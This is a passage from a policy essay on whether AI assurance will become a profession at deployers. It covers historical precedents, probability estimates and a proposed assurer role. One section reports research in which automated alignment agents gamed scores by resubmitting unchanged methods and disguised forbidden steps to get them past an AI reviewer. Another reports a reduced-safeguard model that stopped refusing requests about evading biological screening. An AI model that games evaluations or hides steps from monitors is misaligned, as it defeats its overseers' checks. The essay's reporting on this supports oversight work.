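The other advantages were not necessary. Privacy officers became common without a disaster to prompt their hiring, and American safety engineers became common without a general law requiring employers to hire them. No rule requires bank validators or airline safety directors to hold a particular certificate. Most people in these jobs could not stop anything on their own authority. The jobs lasted anyway, though the lack of authority probably made them less useful.

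Nine cases chosen by hand can't prove much. If someone considered 20 irrelevant features, each present in six of the nine roles at random, the chance that at least one would match the six lasting roles exactly is about 21%. Patterns are also easier to find in histories whose outcomes are already known.

### How AI deployers compare

AI deployers have a recurring problem because developers keep changing the models they rent out, and deployers' own changes can also introduce errors.

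The outside penalty is only partly in place. The EU's duties for deployers of high-risk systems start in December 2027, after one postponement, and American federal regulators have left generative AI out of their guidance on models. But *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites six people who said that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks. State examiners also have their new questions about AI, although Pape describes these as questions they "may use".

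Lawsuits could matter more than examiners. An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, cites a report that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, though from a low base, because few companies used generative AI in 2021. The same report found large gaps in standard insurance policies. A company that must pay its own claims has a reason to prevent errors, much as large factories did under the compensation laws.

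The least certain point is whether the work will keep needing human judgement. Software can already run a fixed test of 1,000 questions about fees, but it is harder to decide whether 12 errors are too many, or to notice that a supplier's test left out the bank's main use.

AI deployers therefore meet one of the three conditions fully and two in part. Each of the failed roles lacked at least one condition almost completely, so AI assurance has better prospects than they did. Its prospects vary by industry. A bank that uses AI to assess loans has far more reason to employ specialists than a shop that uses it to write product descriptions.

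### Four probabilities

The probabilities in the table are judgements. The first two concern organisations in the EU, Britain and the United States that have at least 5,000 employees and use AI to serve customers or make decisions about people.

| Outcome | Probability and date | Main reason | Event that would move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most have a named person who answers for AI assurance | 90% by the end of 2028 | Most large companies already name an executive for AI governance | Down if the EU postpones its deployers' duties again |
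| At least a quarter have a separate function with full-time staff | 30% by the end of 2031 | The problem recurs, but budgets are small | Up if a court or regulator makes a large deployer pay heavily for errors it should have found |
| Employers in several industries commonly ask for the same credential | 20% by the end of 2035 | Few occupations get this far, and several associations are competing | Up if a very large employer requires one certificate, as the US Department of Defense did for security |
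| A general law requires deployers to fill the role with qualified people | 5% by the end of 2035 | Legislators have recently been delaying or removing deployers' duties | Up if an inquiry blames a serious accident on unqualified checkers |

The first outcome is already close. In the survey of security chiefs by IANS and Artico Search, fewer than one in five said that no single executive was accountable for AI governance. The main remaining doubt is whether the accountable executive will answer for testing as well as policy.

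The 30% for a separate function would be higher if need alone led organisations to hire. Nearly all the organisations in the IAPP's survey wanted more staff, but few were recruiting and most budgets would not have covered one specialist's salary. The EU deadline should help, though organisations can meet it by giving the work to existing departments.

The 20% for a shared credential starts from a guess, consistent with Wilensky's "very few", that about one in ten occupations with an association and a certificate becomes a profession. One in ten means odds of 1 to 9. The recurring problem and the partial outside pressure might triple those odds to 3 to 9, or 25%, and the risk that AI systems take over the work lowers this to 20%. The tripling is also a guess. Before the reduction for AI, doubling the odds would give 18% and quadrupling them would give 31%.

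A compulsory role for qualified people is much more likely in a single industry than in general law. NHS England is revising its standards and expects future versions to be legally binding. If they are, English hospitals would have to get a trained, registered clinician to check their software, including AI products. There is perhaps a 50% chance that this will be a legal requirement by the end of 2030. Pape's report on the attorneys general suggests a similar route for American banks, but Congress would have to agree with the attorneys general.

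### Existing staff absorb the work

The most likely alternative to a new profession is that security, privacy and risk staff keep the work. At the end of 2031, the probability that these existing staff will mainly decide whether a tested AI system is good enough to use at the typical large deployer is about 55%. The probability is 15% for dedicated assurance staff, 20% for AI systems and 10% for outside firms. These figures are also judgements. The 15% is lower than the 30% in the table because a quarter of large deployers could have a separate function even if the typical one did not.

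Existing departments have the budgets and already review suppliers. The OCC's framework for bank examiners has sixteen components, including testing, supplier risk, performance monitoring and independent challenge. A large bank already has a department for most of these, so it could divide the work without creating a new post.

This could work well, but the divisions between departments are a weakness. The purchasing team might learn that a supplier will switch to a new model on Monday, while the people who test the assistant find out on Thursday from customers' complaints. The bank would need one person with the authority to make the departments share what they know.

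If banks begin to ask for experience of testing AI models when they advertise for privacy and risk managers, those occupations are absorbing AI assurance work. Separate assurance posts that are refilled after their first holders leave would suggest that a dedicated profession is forming.

### Outside auditors take it over

Outside testers can get access that ordinary customers don't have. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of whether an OpenAI model would help people misuse biology. OpenAI gave SecureBio access on 26 October 2026, including to versions with some safeguards switched off. One of these versions rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening, although earlier models had usually refused them at the same stage. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. OpenAI released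 the model on 17 November, 22 days after SecureBio's work began.

The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so a customer might never have found the weakness. Specialists with this kind of access are the right people to look for faults in the model itself, but having them examine every use at every deployer would be expensive.

The 10% for outside firms would rise if insurers refused to cover AI errors without an outside certificate, or if small deployers relied on the supplier's certificate instead of making their own decision, which may already be common.

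### AI systems do the work

AI agents are already good at improving measurable results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents to train small open models out of ten bad behaviours, including deception, making claims that a source doesn't support, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong).

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score based on several safety tests, and then tried again. The agents couldn't see the test questions, and the researchers disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on an extra test that the researchers had hidden from the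 agents.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the humans closed 20%. The humans were at a disadvantage because they had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts.

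In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to correct the same ten failures in an early version of a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 could write training examples but not invent new training methods. The resulting model scored 65% on a simulated audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

This is repair work, which a deployer usually can't do on a rented model. But a bank could use agents similarly to write new questions about fees, run those questions every night and test changes to the assistant's instructions. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, or about $35,000 for one that ran all year, which is less than a quarter of the median salary the IAPP found for an AI governance specialist.

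The bank would still need someone to design the tests. When the agents worked towards a single test, their improvements did not carry over to other tests. Chen and colleagues therefore envisage people choosing or building the tests, agents searching for promising methods, and people refining what the agents find.

The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. If a bank allows at most 7 errors in 1,000 questions and its assistant makes 12 on average, the assistant would pass about 9% of the time. An agent that secretly ran the test ten times, with new questions each time, would have about a 60% chance of getting at least one pass to show the bank. Other agents tried to disguise forbidden steps to get them past the AI system that reviewed their plans. The researchers caught these attempts and excluded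 them, but a bank would have to know to check for them. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three such projects at Arcadia Impact, argues that people need better tools for inspecting what the agents did.

The results are weaker where nobody can calculate a score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers preferred. It used 92 pairs for which the researchers had given clearly different scores and said they were confident. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers.

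Skill at other work didn't seem to help much. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, luck can easily move a score by ten percentage points, so the test can't reliably rank the models.

The comparison also favours humans less than it appears to, because the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs before giving final scores and the models did not. Before the discussion, researchers agreed only about 53% of the time. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators accepted that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. An assurance officer who judges a difficult case alone may therefore be no better than a model. For hard decisions, arguing the case with a second person might help more than another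 certificate.

Other tests also suggest that models are better at solving a given problem than at deciding what to work on. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best human experts at designing experiments for a fixed research problem, using less than half the computing for the same score. But *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI research proposals with what scientists later published, and found that agents matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

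frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, argues that people still have to decide which measures are worth improving, and why. At a bank, that means deciding that a misquoted repayment fee matters more than a clumsy greeting. An agent could suggest this, but the bank has to live with the choice.

It is also risky to let agents write the whole argument that a system is safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could produce badly misleading safety cases even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone. The paper is about advanced AI, but a hospital could have the same problem on a smaller scale. If one agent writes the hospital's safety case and a similar agent approves it, both may miss the same hazard.

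These weaknesses may not last. On Sherburn's measure, the best models' advantage in designing experiments has doubled about every three months since December 2025. By the end of 2031, AI systems will very probably do most of the routine testing at large deployers. The 20% for AI systems is lower because it concerns the decision to use a system. A regulator or court will want a person to answer for that decision, because a person, unlike an AI agent, can lose a job or a licence if it is a bad one.

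### Decades of precedent at AI's pace

New York began requiring financial firms to have a CISO 22 years after the first CISO was appointed. Some people at AI companies expect AI to change much faster than that. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has predicted a fully automated AI research system by 2028 (cited in Lermen, 2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that AI research would happen with no human involvement by the end of that year. Both work for companies that sell AI, but if they are even roughly right, a credential that matures in 2035 will arrive after many of the most important decisions about AI have been made.

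Posts can spread much faster than professions, though. About 500,000 European organisations had a registered data protection officer a year after the GDPR took effect, and the White House gave agencies 60 days to designate chief AI officers. Individual customers have also got results quickly, without waiting for a new profession. The Dutch government agreed new terms with Microsoft about six months after publishing its consultants' findings, and regulators ordered the repair of affected Airbus aircraft 29 days after the JetBlue flight.

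An organisation that wants to influence model developers in the next few years should therefore start with good tests, a strong contract and someone with the authority to refuse a launch. The credential can come later, but training has to start sooner because people need practice before they can design a good test or find the omission in a supplier's report. If governments require assurance staff only after a disaster, many people will probably be registered but few will be able to do the work.

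### The job that the cases support

The mandate should cover every AI system that serves customers or affects decisions about people, including pilots and bought products. The person who holds the job, here called the assurer, would judge whether each system is good enough for its stated use and test it again after any important change. Managers should not be able to take a system out of scope by adjusting the weight they give its output, as New York employers could. The assurer may have other duties, subject to the X-FAB test for conflicts of interest.

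The assurer should report to the chief risk officer or the chief executive, and be able to write directly to the board. Steve Katz wanted roughly this arrangement for security chiefs. The assurer's funding should come from outside the department that wants the system, unlike the funding for NASA's safety staff before the Columbia disaster.

The assurer should be able to suspend a live system immediately, much as a "competent person" on an American building site can order workers out of a trench. A new system should also need the assurer's approval before launch, which is close to what regulators expected for bank models under the 2011 guidance. The chief executive could overrule the assurer, but only by giving written reasons, with a copy to the board. German safety specialists have a similar right to written reasons. An absolute veto would probably work less well, because it would tempt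 the board to appoint someone who never objects.

Before the purchase, the supplier should provide its test results, known limitations and a list of the checks it expects the customer to make. The NHS is right to make manufacturers prepare such documents in a standard form for every customer. If the supplier rents its model, the model's developer must have the same duty, or the supplier will have nothing to pass on. The developer should also give notice before it changes the model.

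A deployer that finds a serious fault should tell the developer and a regulator, and the developer should warn every other customer that might have the same fault. The JetBlue case shows why this is useful, and the 737 MAX shows what can happen when customers don't know that a dangerous feature exists. A large bank might get such warnings through its contract, but a small customer would have to rely on a law or standard that binds the developer.

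The assurer should be protected from dismissal for doing the job, as data protection officers are, and should also be covered by the stricter German rule that an employer needs a serious reason to remove the officer. Frank internal reports also need protection, because the SolarWinds case alarmed security chiefs. None of these protections should cover someone who hides a failure from a regulator, as Joe Sullivan did at Uber.

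The credential should require several years of relevant work, as the CISSP does, and a practical exam. Holders should also be registered with a body that can strike them off, as nurses and doctors are. New York's rules for bias auditors lacked any such test of competence. Until a suitable credential exists, employers can give candidates a realistic task and judge the result.

### A large bank and a small clinic

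A bank with millions of customers could employ a team, but a clinic with two doctors and a nurse, which uses one AI tool to write up consultations, can't. The clinic could share a qualified officer with other clinics and give the nurse a few hours a month for local checks.

| Feature | Large bank | Small clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | All important AI systems, with five full-time staff | One note-taking tool, with a nurse and an officer shared by 20 clinics |
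| Reporting line | Chief risk officer, with access to the board | The doctor in charge of the clinic |
| Power to stop | Suspends systems and blocks launches, unless overruled in writing | The nurse can switch the tool off, and the doctors type their own notes |
| Documents | Test results and notice of changes, set out in the contract | The same standard safety case that every clinic receives |
| Incident reports | Directly from the developer and the regulator | From the supplier or health service, through the shared officer |
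| Protection from dismissal | Board approval and a serious reason | The same legal rule, and other clinics to work for |
| Credential | Registered head of team, testers hired on a practical task | Registered clinician as shared officer, short course for the nurse |

At the median salary for AI governance specialists, the bank's five people would cost about $760,000 a year, a small expense for a large bank. The team could test each new version of the assistant within a day or two. Its main difficulty would be keeping enough influence to delay a launch that senior people want.

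The clinic's main difficulty is that it sees too few errors. Suppose its tool leaves 3% of allergies out of its summaries, and the nurse checks 30 consultations in which a patient mentioned one. There is a 40% chance that the nurse will find no omissions and conclude that the tool works. If all 20 clinics make the same check and send the results to the shared officer, they can expect to find about 18 omissions in 600 consultations. The officer could then show the supplier a pattern and warn the clinics to enter allergies by hand until the supplier fixes the tool.
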